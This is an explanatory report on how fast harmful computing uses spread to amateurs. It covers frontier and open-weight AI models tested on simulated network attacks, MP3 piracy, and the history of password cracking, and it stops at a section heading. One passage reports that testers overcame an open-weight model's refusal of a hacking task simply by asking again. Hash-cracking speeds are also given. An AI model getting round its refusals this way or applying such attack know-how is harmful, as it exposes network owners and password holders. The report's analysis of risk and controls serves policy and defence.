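# How quickly harmful uses spread once computing power makes them cheap for amateurs

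## The question, and the five dates needed to answer it

Harmful uses of computers often begin as expert work on expensive machines. Then hardware gets cheaper, somebody writes convenient software, and people with no training can do at home what once took a laboratory. Policy writers call this process proliferation when the thing spreading is dangerous. Music copying, password cracking and faked video all spread this way, at different speeds. AI developers keep finding abilities in their newest systems that may spread the same way.

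When a laboratory or government finds a dangerous capability in a system that few people can afford or access, it has to estimate how long amateurs will take to get that capability too. An amateur here means a person or small group with no specialist training or institutional backing and at most a few thousand dollars of equipment.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies' unreleased models had helped researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also moved up their deadline for replacing their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They see no immediate threat to the public, but choosing such a deadline requires some guess about when other people will find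 the same flaws.

An earlier case partly answers the question. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too good at exploiting software vulnerabilities for general release. The company gave it only to a small group of large technology firms, hoping they could strengthen their systems first, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic expected many other companies to develop comparable models within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three simulated computer networks, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

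The forecast looks about right, near the early end of its range, as a forecast of when another company would have such a model. Nobody can grade it as a forecast of when amateurs would break into real networks, because that is a different event with its own date. Treating such events as one causes much confusion about "how long we have."

### Compute, weights and the two main controls

Compute is the computing work, or the hardware, needed to train or run a program. People often measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5×10^26 FLOP. A good gaming graphics card performs roughly 10^14 FLOP per second, so it would need about 160,000 years to do the same amount of work.

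Training a model costs far more than running it once. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. A developer does this about once per model generation, using millions of processor-hours, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), whereas each run costs a little. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at breaking into a simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

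GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run them and change them. An amateur who gets such a model doesn't have to pay to train one. AISI stresses that the developer cannot undo the release, since copies run on private machines where nobody can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the misuse risk of the very largest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced actors, because serving and adapting those models takes money and expertise.

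Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small amount of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. It can teach the model a specialist skill or remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Attackers can sometimes get past refusals without fine-tuning. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply by asking again.

A compute threshold is a legal or policy rule that applies to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A rule set at 10^26 FLOP, for example, would cover Grok 4 and might require its developer to test for and report dangerous abilities. The amount of compute stands in for capability, which is much harder to measure in advance.

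Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, to more people or with fewer limits each time. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is an example. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) calls it a "defender-first window" when selected defenders get the model before the public does. The window gives them an exclusive head start only if they have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

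### The five dates

Five events mark the passage of a harmful use from experts to amateurs.

- First demonstration: experts show that the thing can be done, at whatever cost.
- Amateur affordability: hardware that an amateur can buy or rent is enough to do it. Another name is hardware feasibility.
- Packaged tool: software appears that lets a person do it without understanding how it works.
- First recorded harm: the earliest documented harmful use by amateurs. The true first use may be earlier, since victims do not always notice or report.
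- Widespread harm: harmful use passes a stated level, such as a number of victims, users or reports a year. Whoever makes the estimate should pick the level before looking at the data, or the date will drift to wherever it suits the argument.

The table shows the dates as a timeline from left to right and marks where each kind of control acts directly. Delaying an early date can also delay the later ones.

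| Control | First demonstration | Amateur affordability | Packaged tool | First recorded harm | Widespread harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | can delay | can delay | | | |
| Staged release | | can delay | can delay | | |
| Action against tools and their sellers | | | can delay | | can delay |
| Defensive work | | | | can delay | can delay |

A compute threshold can delay the first demonstration if the duties it imposes slow a large training run. It can also delay the date when amateurs can afford the harmful use, if those duties hold up publication of the model's weights. Staged release comes too late to delay the first demonstration, because the developer already has the model, but it can hold back the weights and packaged tools, including a public chatbot that answers harmful requests. Defensive work makes a given act less likely to succeed but doesn't change the attacker's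 costs.

The table shows the usual order, but some cases don't follow it. A skilled hobbyist may do harm before anyone writes a convenient tool, and a company may sell a capability as an online service before home hardware is powerful enough for it.

A lag is the time between two of these dates, and it is nearly useless if the reader doesn't know which two. Unless stated otherwise, lags here run from when amateurs can afford the computing power to when the harm is widespread. Computing cost is no longer the obstacle by the first of those dates, so the length of the lag depends on other factors, such as skill, motive, software and whether victims are within reach.

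Most of the available figures measure how far one AI model lags behind another, rather than how long a harmful use takes to spread. In July 2026 AISI found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for the later GLM-5.3 using a different index. Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the frontier of six to twelve months before. It warned that the true gap may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. These figures help to date when amateurs can afford a capability.

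Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can work out the flaw by reading the fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. On cost alone, then, amateurs could afford this capability no later than 2026. The experiment does not give the date of a packaged tool or of a first recorded harm. Researchers have to look for those separately, in hacking forums and incident reports.

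Commey raises a further complication, which is that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get one. States and organised criminals may steal the weights, copy the model through its public interface or use a foreign equivalent. If they manage this faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction can set the defenders back more. The model behind the argument is simple. Let *q* be the usefulness of the capability to some group and *λ* the yearly rate at which that group finds a substitute under restriction. The expected capability that an immediate release would add for the group, judged *t* years on, is

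*q*·e^(−*λt*).

With Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, the gain falls to about 39% of *q* after one year and 15% after two. For opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes, *λ* is near zero and the gain stays close to *q*. These rates are assumptions, but the contrast holds over a wide range of them, so withholding can be futile against intelligence agencies without being futile against amateurs.

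### Why the frontier gets dearer while a fixed capability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whatever the best models can do at a given date. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive over time, while reaching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper.

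Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so spending 3.5 times as much buys about five times the compute. Developers are therefore using better hardware to train larger models while also spending much more.

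Anyone content with last year's result can get it for less money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz attribute the fall to both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a language model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the newest models rose between three- and eighteenfold.

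How fast the fixed level gets cheaper is in dispute, and the dispute matters a lot for an estimate. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find a thirteenfold fall each year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) has 71% a year and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) only about 40%. Suppose some harmful task costs $100,000 to run today and an amateur can spend $2,000. The price has to fall fiftyfold, which takes ln 50 divided by the yearly rate of decline in logarithms:

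| Estimate | Price falls each year by a factor of | Years to fall fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13 | 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| *The Price of Intelligence* | 1.7 | 7.7 |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date, and Gundlach and colleagues base their main figures on the models that offered the best score for the money. The two slower figures are price indices, which adjust statistically for quality across the models on sale. An attacker looks for the cheapest option that works, so the faster figures are probably more accurate for misuse, though a benchmark score is an imperfect proxy for a real break-in. Roodman and Bye also find that the price decline slows,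 from 75-fold a year when a performance level is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Misuse by amateurs is a fixed-capability problem because a target such as a water company's control system does not get harder to attack when a laboratory trains a bigger model. Toner compares the situation to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The same distinction applies to export controls on chips, which can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of processors but are useless against someone with eight in a basement.

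In a footnote, Toner considers the objection that the frontier may be what counts after all if defenders always have better models than attackers. She grants that having better models can help defenders to some extent in some cases. But defenders must install what those models make possible, and a hospital running ten-year-old software gets no protection from a model it does not use. The objection does show that a "fixed" capability level is relative to the state of the defences, so a careful estimate specifies both.

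### The procedure

An estimate of the time left goes through seven steps, in this order.

1. Name the capability, at a level that somebody can test. "Hacking" will not do. "Completing a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network without active defenders" will; AISI has such a test and thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours.
2. Date the events. Write down which of the five have happened, with the evidence for each, and leave the rest blank.
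3. Compare past cases, using lags with the same start and the same end.
4. Find the scarce ingredient, meaning whatever holds the harm back once computing is cheap. Many people expected a flood of disinformation somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but as Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* observes, that harm had other bottlenecks, while sexual deepfakes made with open-weight image models did arrive.
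5. Project the cost by two routes. On the release route somebody publishes or leaks the weights, and the amateur pays only to run them. On the retraining route the amateur waits until training such a model from scratch is cheap enough. The earlier date is the one that counts.
6. Judge the controls: which date each one moves, for whom, and by how many months.
7. Plan the defensive work to fit the time between knowing that the capability is coming and its being widely available, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer. If replacing a system takes three years and the estimate is eighteen months, the plan needs a stopgap as well as an early start.

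## File sharing: from playable MP3s to Napster

Music copying is a convenient first case because the engineers, pirates, companies and courts involved all left dated records. The capability is sending a stranger a commercial recording over a network at close to CD quality. The harm is copyright infringement, which is mild compared with an attack on a power grid. Economists still disagree about how much it cost the record companies. The harm counts as widespread here once a million people a month use a program for such copying.

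### What compression changed

A CD holds 44,100 samples per second for each of two channels, at 16 bits a sample. A three-minute song therefore takes 44,100 × 16 × 2 × 180 = 254 million bits, or about 31.75 megabytes (MB). Downloading it over a telephone modem at 28,800 bits per second (28.8 kbps) took more than two hours, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about MPEG Audio Layer-3* (1997) from Fraunhofer IIS, the German research institute that led the development of MP3.

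An MP3 encoder saves space by storing less of the detail that listeners wouldn't hear. It splits the sound into frequency bands and estimates how much noise the louder sounds in each band will hide. Then it stores each band with just enough precision to keep the errors below that level. Opticom's *Welcome to WinPlay3 V2.0*, the help file for an early player, explains that decoding takes much less work. So one person could do the slow work of encoding a song, and everyone else needed only a machine fast enough to play it.

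At 128 kbps, which Fraunhofer rated as CD quality, the same song takes 2.88 MB, about an eleventh of the original. The download times below assume the line ran at full speed throughout, which it rarely did.

| Connection | CD track, 31.75 MB | MP3, 2.88 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 28.8 kbps modem | 2 h 27 min | 13 min 20 s |
| 56 kbps modem | 1 h 16 min | 6 min 51 s |
| 1 Mbps broadband | 4 min 14 s | 23 s |

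Someone with a 56 kbps modem could download an MP3 almost as fast as a broadband customer could download the uncompressed track. For single songs, compression accounted for most of the reduction in download time that people usually credit to broadband.

### Dating the five events

*First demonstration.* In 1987 the Fraunhofer team built a rack of signal processors that could compress music in real time, using a forerunner of MP3. Before that the method existed only as a slow computer simulation, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *The mp3 History*. By spring 1990 the institute could send music at CD-like quality over a digital telephone line. The standards group MPEG settled the MP3 format at a meeting in London in November 1992 (Haas 2020, *30 years of MP3*). The lags below start from 1992 because MP3 is the format people went on to copy. Starting from 1990 would add two and a half years to the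 first lag.

*Amateur affordability.* Only very expensive hardware could make MP3s until Fraunhofer released its encoder program, l3enc, on 13 July 1994, according to RareWares' *FhG l3enc MP3 Encoder*. The program's readme file, Fraunhofer IIS's *ISO-MPEG Audio Layer 3 software only Encoder and Decoder for PCs* (1994), gives timings for a 486DX2/66, a common PC processor of the day. It needed 14 minutes to encode one minute of stereo music and three minutes to decode it. A three-minute song thus took 42 minutes to make and nine to unpack before anyone could hear it. That is tedious, but an amateur could do it. (Fraunhofer's own history puts this software in 1995, but the readme bears the date 19 July 1994.)

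Real-time playback came about a year later, in 1995, with WinPlay3, the first real-time MP3 player for Windows. It played full stereo on a Pentium but only mono on a 486DX2/66. By late 1997 Fraunhofer reported that playing a song used under 30% of the capacity of a 90 MHz Pentium, by then an old machine.

The earliest recorded harm rests on one participant's memory. In *History of MP3*, a pirate who signs as genocidex recalls a group called Digital Music Audio copying tracks from CDs to an internet server from about January 1995. In *The Dawn of Online Music Piracy*, the journalist Stephen Witt describes Usenet, a network of discussion groups, as full of pirated music files by late 1995, though most were short demonstrations. The first group with a firm date is Compress 'Da Audio, whose founder copied Metallica's "Until It Sleeps" on 10 August 1996, according to mp3scene.info's *Compress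 'Da Audio (CDA)*. The group sent the song through the post on four floppy disks.

*Packaged tool.* Winamp, released on 21 April 1997, made it easy to line up and play MP3s (How-To Geek, *Twenty years ago Winamp was the future. Now it’s a distant memory*), but listeners still had to know which servers and chat channels had the songs. Napster, which Shawn Fanning wrote at 18 and released in June 1999, was the packaged tool for the whole activity because it put searching, copying and playing into one program.

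*Widespread harm.* February 2000 is a safer date than November 1999. The research firm Media Metrix, which measured actual use, counted 1.1 million American users of Napster in February 2000 and 6.7 million in August, according to Deseret News' *Napster software application usage soars 500* (2000). A press release from Napster (2000) dates the program's millionth download to 19 November 1999, but A&M Records' *Brief of Plaintiffs / Appellees* gives Napster only about 200,000 users when the record companies sued that December. Both figures could be right, since the download count includes people who tried the program once or installed it twice. Widespread harm may have begun earlier, because nobody measured the audience of the MP3 websites that came before Napster.

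| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration, November 1992 | Amateur affordability, July 1994 | 1 year 8 months |
| Amateur affordability, July 1994 | First recorded harm, January 1995 (or August 1996, on firmer evidence) | 6 months (or 2 years 1 month) |
| Amateur affordability, July 1994 | Packaged tool, June 1999 | 4 years 11 months |
| Packaged tool, June 1999 | Widespread harm, February 2000 | 8 months |
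| Amateur affordability, July 1994 | Widespread harm, February 2000 | 5 years 7 months |

The lag of five and a half years does not depend much on the number of users chosen as the threshold. A threshold ten times higher, ten million American home users, gives a lag of six to six and a half years, since Napster passed that number between August 2000 and January 2001. With the original threshold, measuring from real-time playback in 1995 gives a lag of about four and a half years.

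### What was missing between 1994 and 1999

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, lists five things a copying network needs: a way to add new material, a way to carry it, devices to play it on, a way to search, and storage. Home computers could play MP3s by 1995, but the researchers think storage, CD-copying software and internet access reached mainstream users only around 1998.

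Bandwidth was clearly scarce for pirates who mailed floppy disks in 1996, but mass copying began before most users had home broadband. Biddle and colleagues still described 56 kbps modems as most users' connection in 2002, after Napster had come and gone. Fast lines mattered more for supply. On Gnutella, a later network, a tiny fraction of computers provided most of the files. Universities also had fast lines, and TechSpot reports that many began blocking Napster in early 2000, saying it took up about half of their external traffic.

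Napster added a way to search for songs on other people's computers. *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling, describes how it worked. When a user signed in, the program sent the names of the MP3s in that user's shared folder to Napster's servers, which added them to a live directory. Another user could type in an artist or title and get a list of matching files. When that user chose one, the server sent the internet address of the computer that held it, and the user's computer copied the song directly from that machine. Napster's servers never stored any music. Each new user who shared files made the directory longer, which attracted more users.

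After almost five years without a tool like Napster, a million Americans were using it within eight months, so its index was probably the scarcest part of file sharing by 1999. But a Napster launched in 1996 would also have had few songs to list and few people online to want them. mp3scene.info's *Observations from an archivist* describes an archive with one pirate release from 1996, 49 from 1997, 796 from 1998 and 3,401 from 1999. Old releases are harder to find, which exaggerates the growth, but supply was evidently rising fast before Napster existed.

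### How long the controls held

Fraunhofer itself imposed the earliest control. According to Witt, the free version of its encoder was supposed to make only low-quality files and stop working after 20 uses, but people soon cracked it. According to Fraunhofer's history, a student in Australia bought the full software with a stolen credit card number in 1996 and gave it away online. In August that year, a pirate group posted instructions with the serial numbers needed to unlock the encoder. The restriction lasted about two years at most, counting from July 1994.

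Copyright holders then targeted the websites and servers that offered MP3s, and their threatening letters cleared such sites from the mainstream soon after they appeared. Napster avoided this weakness by leaving the songs on users' own machines, but its directory was still in one place, under one company's control.

The suit against Napster took 19 months to stop the service. A district judge ordered the company on 26 July 2000 to stop helping people copy the plaintiffs' music, but the appeals court suspended the order while it heard the case. In February 2001 the appeals court upheld most of the ruling. Napster then had to block songs that the record companies listed, but users got round the filter by changing the file names, as Judge Beezer explains in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002). The company switched to a filter that recognised the sound itself, suspended copying while it got the filter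 working, and never resumed it. The service was still offline on 11 July 2001, when Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that blocking 99.4% of the listed songs was not enough, according to Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?*.

By then Napster's audience had already peaked, at 26.4 million home users in 14 countries in February 2001. ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps* (2001) reports that by June the number of users had fallen 31% and the time spent on the program 65%. Some users moved elsewhere. Over seven weeks that summer, Napster's website lost 1.45 million weekly American visitors, while four rivals, KaZaA, BearShare, Audiogalaxy and iMesh, gained about 570,000 between them, roughly 40% of Napster's loss. Website visits are a poor measure of how much people copy, however.

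Gnutella was harder to sue than Napster because it had no central directory. Each computer passes search requests on to others, and anyone can write a program that joins the network. Programmers at Nullsoft, the company behind Winamp, released it in March 2000, more than a year before Napster closed. By May 2001 one Gnutella program had about a million users, according to HITS Daily Double's *Napster Shares Its User Base* (2001). Closing Napster therefore did not bring the number of people copying files below a million, but it kept that number below Napster's peak for at least some months, since no rival was close to that size.

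Copy protection did no better for music. *The Emergence of Napster and P2P File Sharing in 1999* reports that Virgin Records sold David Bowie's album *hours...* as a protected download in September 1999, two weeks before the CD came out. The CD had no copy protection, so protecting the download could prevent unauthorized copying for two weeks at most.

Unlike music CDs, film DVDs were encrypted. The first DVD players went on sale in Japan in November 1996, and DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption, appeared just under three years later, in October 1999. It worked on every encrypted disc, and its code spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. Maass (2000) reported in *The Supercool Top-Secret DVD-Decoder Song* that one programmer set the method to music, and that the song topped MP3.com's folk chart before the site took it down.

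Film piracy became widespread only years after DeCSS broke the encryption on DVDs, because the files were still too large for most people to download easily. A full single-layer DVD holds 4.7 gigabytes, which would take about eight days to download over a 56 kbps modem. Biddle and colleagues wrote in 2002 that even with compression, only very determined or price-sensitive people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars.

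### Why copying networks survive enforcement

Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" for any collection of networks and tools that people use to share digital content, including friends swapping discs. (The word now usually means anonymous parts of the internet.) They assumed that some users will always get a widely sold work in a form they can copy, that people will copy a work if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people. On these assumptions, copy protection has to work against everybody, because one expert who defeats it can supply everyone else.

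The researchers thought the law could take away only one of the five things a network needs, the global search index, and they expected further legal setbacks for any network that had one. But people would then go back to copying among friends, now with cheap disc burners and large hard drives. Most people belong to several circles, such as a family, a dormitory and an old school, so popular songs would pass quickly from one to the next. The argument depends on those links, and the researchers concede that even weak copy protection would be highly effective if the circles were isolated.

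They advised the industry to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost. They thought stronger protection might drive paying customers away, because a locked song is worth less to its buyer than a free copy.

The advice about convenience has held up well. Apple opened its iTunes Music Store in 2003 with 200,000 songs at 99 cents each, according to 3DTested's *The U.S. patent for MP3 audio was granted on this day*. Later, subscription services such as Spotify offered nearly everything for a monthly fee. Millions of people paid although free copies were still easy to find. The prediction about protection has been less accurate. Apple's songs carried copy protection until 2009, and streaming services still encrypt theirs. Customers have mostly put up with it, presumably because the services are easy to use.

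The organised MP3 piracy scene grew exponentially from 1995 until 2004 or 2005 and then withered, according to Huizing and van der Wal (2014), in *Explaining the rise and fall of the Warez MP3 scene*. They attribute the decline mainly to the loss of the communal spirit that had driven the scene. People could still copy music, but the practice shrank when they had less reason to do it. A cheap legal service can draw music fans away from piracy, but this remedy would do little against harms such as blackmail, which have no legal substitute.

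### How much harm there was

The argument about lost sales began in the Napster case, where the district court accepted evidence that Napster reduced CD sales among college students. According to Streaming Media's *Judge Shuts Down Napster*, the research firm Jupiter reported in 2000 that Napster users were 45% more likely to increase their spending on music, and its analyst Aram Sinnreich objected that most of the fall in sales near colleges had come before Napster's launch. Jupiter's figure is weak evidence that copying helped sales, because keen music fans download more and buy more whether or not downloading affects buying.

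Economists have disagreed about how much file sharing reduced album sales. *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf, 2007) matched records of downloads from late 2002 to American album sales. It used German school holidays as a natural experiment, since German students at home shared more files with Americans but had no influence on what Americans wanted to buy. The estimated effect on sales was indistinguishable from zero. *Testing File Sharing's Impact on Music Album Sales in Cities* (Stan Liebowitz, 2008) compared American cities with different levels of internet use and concluded that file sharing explained the whole decline in album sales. Liebowitz also disputed the data and the holiday method behind the zero result. Most later studies have found some loss, so zero looks too low, but the size of the loss is still unsettled.

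The lags in the table are based on the number of people who used a copying program, so the dispute over sales doesn't affect them. A lag measured to a given amount of lost revenue could be longer, and by Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's estimate, losses might never have reached that amount.

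## Password cracking: from specialised machines to graphics cards

Unlike file sharing, which needed songs, an index and an audience before it could spread, password cracking needs only a stolen list of scrambled passwords and a computer to make guesses. Every guess is the same small calculation and none depends on the result of another, so twice the hardware makes twice as many guesses. The cracker also knows at once when a guess is right. If cheaper computing alone ever determines how fast a harmful use spreads, it should do so for password cracking.

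The capability considered here is recovering most of the passwords in a list stolen from a large website. We count it as widespread once people working outside any institution crack a million passwords from a single list.

### How guessing works

A well-designed system stores only a hash of each password, which is a fixed-length string produced by a hash function that is very hard to reverse. At login, the system hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file of hashes can't read the passwords but can hash guesses and look for matches. The thief does this on their own machine, so the website can't lock the account after five wrong guesses.

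Robert Morris and Ken Thompson built such a scheme into the Unix operating system at Bell Laboratories. Earlier systems kept the passwords themselves in a protected file, and the protection often failed. At MIT in the early 1960s, a software error swapped two temporary files, and for a while every terminal printed the whole password file when someone logged in. In *Password Security*, Morris and Thompson (1979) reported that testing one password took 1.25 milliseconds on a PDP-11/70 minicomputer, so an attacker could make 800 guesses a second.

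There are 26^6, or 309 million, possible passwords of six lower-case letters, and the PDP-11 could try them all in 107 hours. Trying every six-character password drawn from all 95 printable characters would take 29 years. But people don't choose passwords at random. Of 3,289 passwords that Morris and Thompson collected from users, 86% were either short, simple strings or entries in a dictionary or list of names. A five-minute dictionary search found about a third of the passwords.

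One installation tried to solve the problem by issuing random eight-character passwords. Testing every possible combination would have taken 112 years, but the random number generator had so few starting values that a user worked out every password it could issue and tested them all in about a minute.

Morris and Thompson made each guess slower with a new hash function, crypt, which ran a cipher called DES 25 times. They also added a salt, a random number that the system mixes into each password before hashing and stores beside the result. Without salt, one calculation tests a guess against every password on the list, but with 4,096 possible salts, testing a guess against a large list takes up to 4,096 times as much work. Chips that ran DES about a thousand times faster than software were already on sale, so Morris and Thompson altered the cipher slightly to make those chips useless for guessing.

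### Two decades of faster guesses

Each crypt guess took a fixed amount of computation, while computers kept getting faster. In 1989 David Feldmeier and Philip Karn reported that ten years of better hardware and software had raised the number of guesses per second per dollar about 100,000-fold. In 1999 Niels Provos and David Mazières reported that in 1977 a VAX minicomputer could make 3.6 guesses a second. On the fastest Alpha processor they could use, searching all eight-character passwords would take 875 years, which implies about 240,000 guesses a second. That is a 67,000-fold increase in 22 years, or a doubling every 16 to 17 months, and some of it came from better programming.

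Alec Muffett released Crack, a free, packaged program for guessing Unix passwords, in 1991. He recalls his starting speed in *When I wrote Crack I could make three password guesses per second*. At that rate, trying a 250,000-word dictionary takes about 23 hours for each salt. Later in the decade, a Pentium home computer could make 5,000 to 10,000 guesses a second, depending on the program, and finish the same dictionary in under a minute.

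Exhaustive search of stronger passwords still required unusual machines. Kedem and Ishihara (1999), in *Brute Force Attack on UNIX Passwords with SIMD Computer*, used PixelFlow, a parallel computer designed for generating images, to crack a large fraction of Unix passwords in two to three days. Graphics hardware suited password guessing because it applies one operation to many pieces of data at once, but ordinary people didn't have graphics hardware they could program this way.

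### The DES machine

Breaking DES itself gives a cleaner measure of what computing costs, because computers pick its keys at random and an attacker can't use a dictionary to shorten the search. The US government adopted DES as a standard cipher in 1977. It has 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion.

The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie began estimating the price of a machine that could try every key when the government published the proposed standard in March 1975. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls that his first figure was $650 million for a machine that would take a week. By the time he and Martin Hellman published their analysis in 1977, they had reduced the estimate to $20 million for a machine that would take a day. Their design called for a million chips, each testing a million keys a second.

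Government experts disagreed. At a workshop of the US standards bureau, now called NIST, estimates for a machine ready in 1990 were at least $72 million. One participant estimated $200 million and thought nobody would ever build it. Others claimed the cost would fall tenfold every five years.

More designs followed, but no publicly known machine appeared for two decades. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research designed one that would cost under $1 million and find a DES key every three hours. He remarked that a director at his company could hide that amount in a budget. In 1997 volunteers across the internet pooled their computers and found a key in five months, and in 1998 another group took 39 days. Diffie pointed out that such efforts can win contests but are no use for spying, because a spy can't recruit thousands of strangers in secret.

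The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to prove that the government was understating the danger. In July 1998, EFF announced that the machine had cost less than $250,000 and had found a key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. Testing every possible key at that speed would take nine and a half days, so EFF was somewhat lucky to find the right one after about a quarter of the search.

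In 1979 Diffie and Hellman expected their $20 million machine to cost $200,000 within a decade. EFF spent about that much nine years after the deadline, on a machine with an eleventh of the speed. EFF's machine tested only seven times as many keys per second per dollar as the 1977 design, while a tenfold fall in cost every five years would have given a factor of about 16,000. This comparison understates how much the hardware improved, because the $20 million was a price on paper that other experts thought far too low. Most of EFF's money also went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, so a second machine would have been much cheaper.

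EFF's director, Barry Steinhardt, said a teenager might build a DES cracker for a science fair within five years. But custom chips don't suit amateurs well, because somebody has to design them and they do only one job. EFF's machine couldn't guess Unix passwords, although Provos and Mazières calculated that a comparable machine could try every eight-character password in 22 days.

### Graphics cards

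Amateurs eventually cracked passwords with graphics cards, whose development gamers had paid for. A graphics card contains hundreds or thousands of simple processors, and in 2007 Nvidia released software that let programmers use them for general calculation. The Security Ledger (2012) dates the surge in cracking speeds to about the same year.

At a conference in Oslo in December 2012, password researcher Jeremi Gosney presented a cluster of five servers with 25 AMD graphics cards that ran Hashcat, a widely used cracking program. There are 95^8, or 6.6 quadrillion, possible eight-character passwords, and the time needed to try them all depended heavily on the hash function. The Security Ledger reported the speeds below, and the times are the number of possible passwords divided by those speeds.

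| Hash function | Guesses a second | Time to try all 95^8 passwords |
|---|---|---|
| NTLM, used by Windows | 348 billion | 5.3 hours |
| MD5 | 180 billion | 10 hours |
| SHA-1 | 63 billion | 29 hours |
| sha512crypt | 364,000 | 580 years |
| bcrypt at cost 5 | 71,000 | 2,960 years |

Goodin (2012), in *25-GPU cluster cracks every standard Windows password in <6 hours*, rounded the top speed to 350 billion guesses per second, which changes the first cracking time by about two minutes. Gosney said 5.5 hours. On average, a cracker finds a random password halfway through the search.

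An older Windows hash, LM, was weaker still. It converted letters to capitals and split a 14-character password into two halves of seven, so a cracker had to search 69^7 combinations instead of 69^14. The cluster made 20 billion LM guesses a second and could try every combination in about six minutes. Because LM also uses DES, the cluster can be roughly compared with EFF's machine, which was more than four times as fast 14 years earlier. Custom chips were still better for this, but anyone could buy graphics cards in a shop.

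A commenter on The Security Ledger's *New 25 GPU Monster Devours Passwords in Seconds* (2012) guessed that the cluster cost $20,000 to $30,000 to build. That is too much for an amateur, but a cracker could start with a single card, which could try every eight-character NTLM password in five and a half days. By 2012 a cracker could also rent computing power through CloudCracker, an online service that would test a stolen hash against hundreds of millions of likely passwords for under $200.

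### Dating the spread

In June 2012 somebody posted 6.4 million password hashes from the networking site LinkedIn online. Gosney and a partner eventually cracked between 90% and 95% of them, at least 5.7 million passwords. Gosney was experienced, and he analysed the passwords rather than breaking into accounts, but the case shows that people could crack passwords on this scale without institutional support. June 2012 is therefore a reasonable proxy for when harm became widespread, though hobbyists may well have cracked more than a million passwords from an earlier list.

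| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1979 at the latest, Morris and Thompson |
| Packaged tool | 1991, Crack |
| Amateur affordability | about 2007, with graphics cards |
| First recorded harm | no firm date |
| Widespread harm | June 2012 at the latest |

The lag from amateur affordability to widespread harm is thus about five years, close to the five and a half for file sharing, but this estimate is less certain. The first harm is hard to date because cracking leaves no trace on the victim's system, and an earlier case of mass cracking would shorten the lag. Counting from the mid-1990s, when a home computer could already find the weak passwords that most people chose, would lengthen it to more than 15 years.

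Unlike in file sharing, the packaged tool came first, some 16 years before graphics cards made thorough searches cheap. Crackers in the 1990s had the software and enough computing power to crack weak passwords. But they had few stolen password lists large enough to justify millions of guesses, because few websites had millions of accounts. So even password cracking, the case closest to pure computing, depended on a supply of victims.

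### Making each guess cost more

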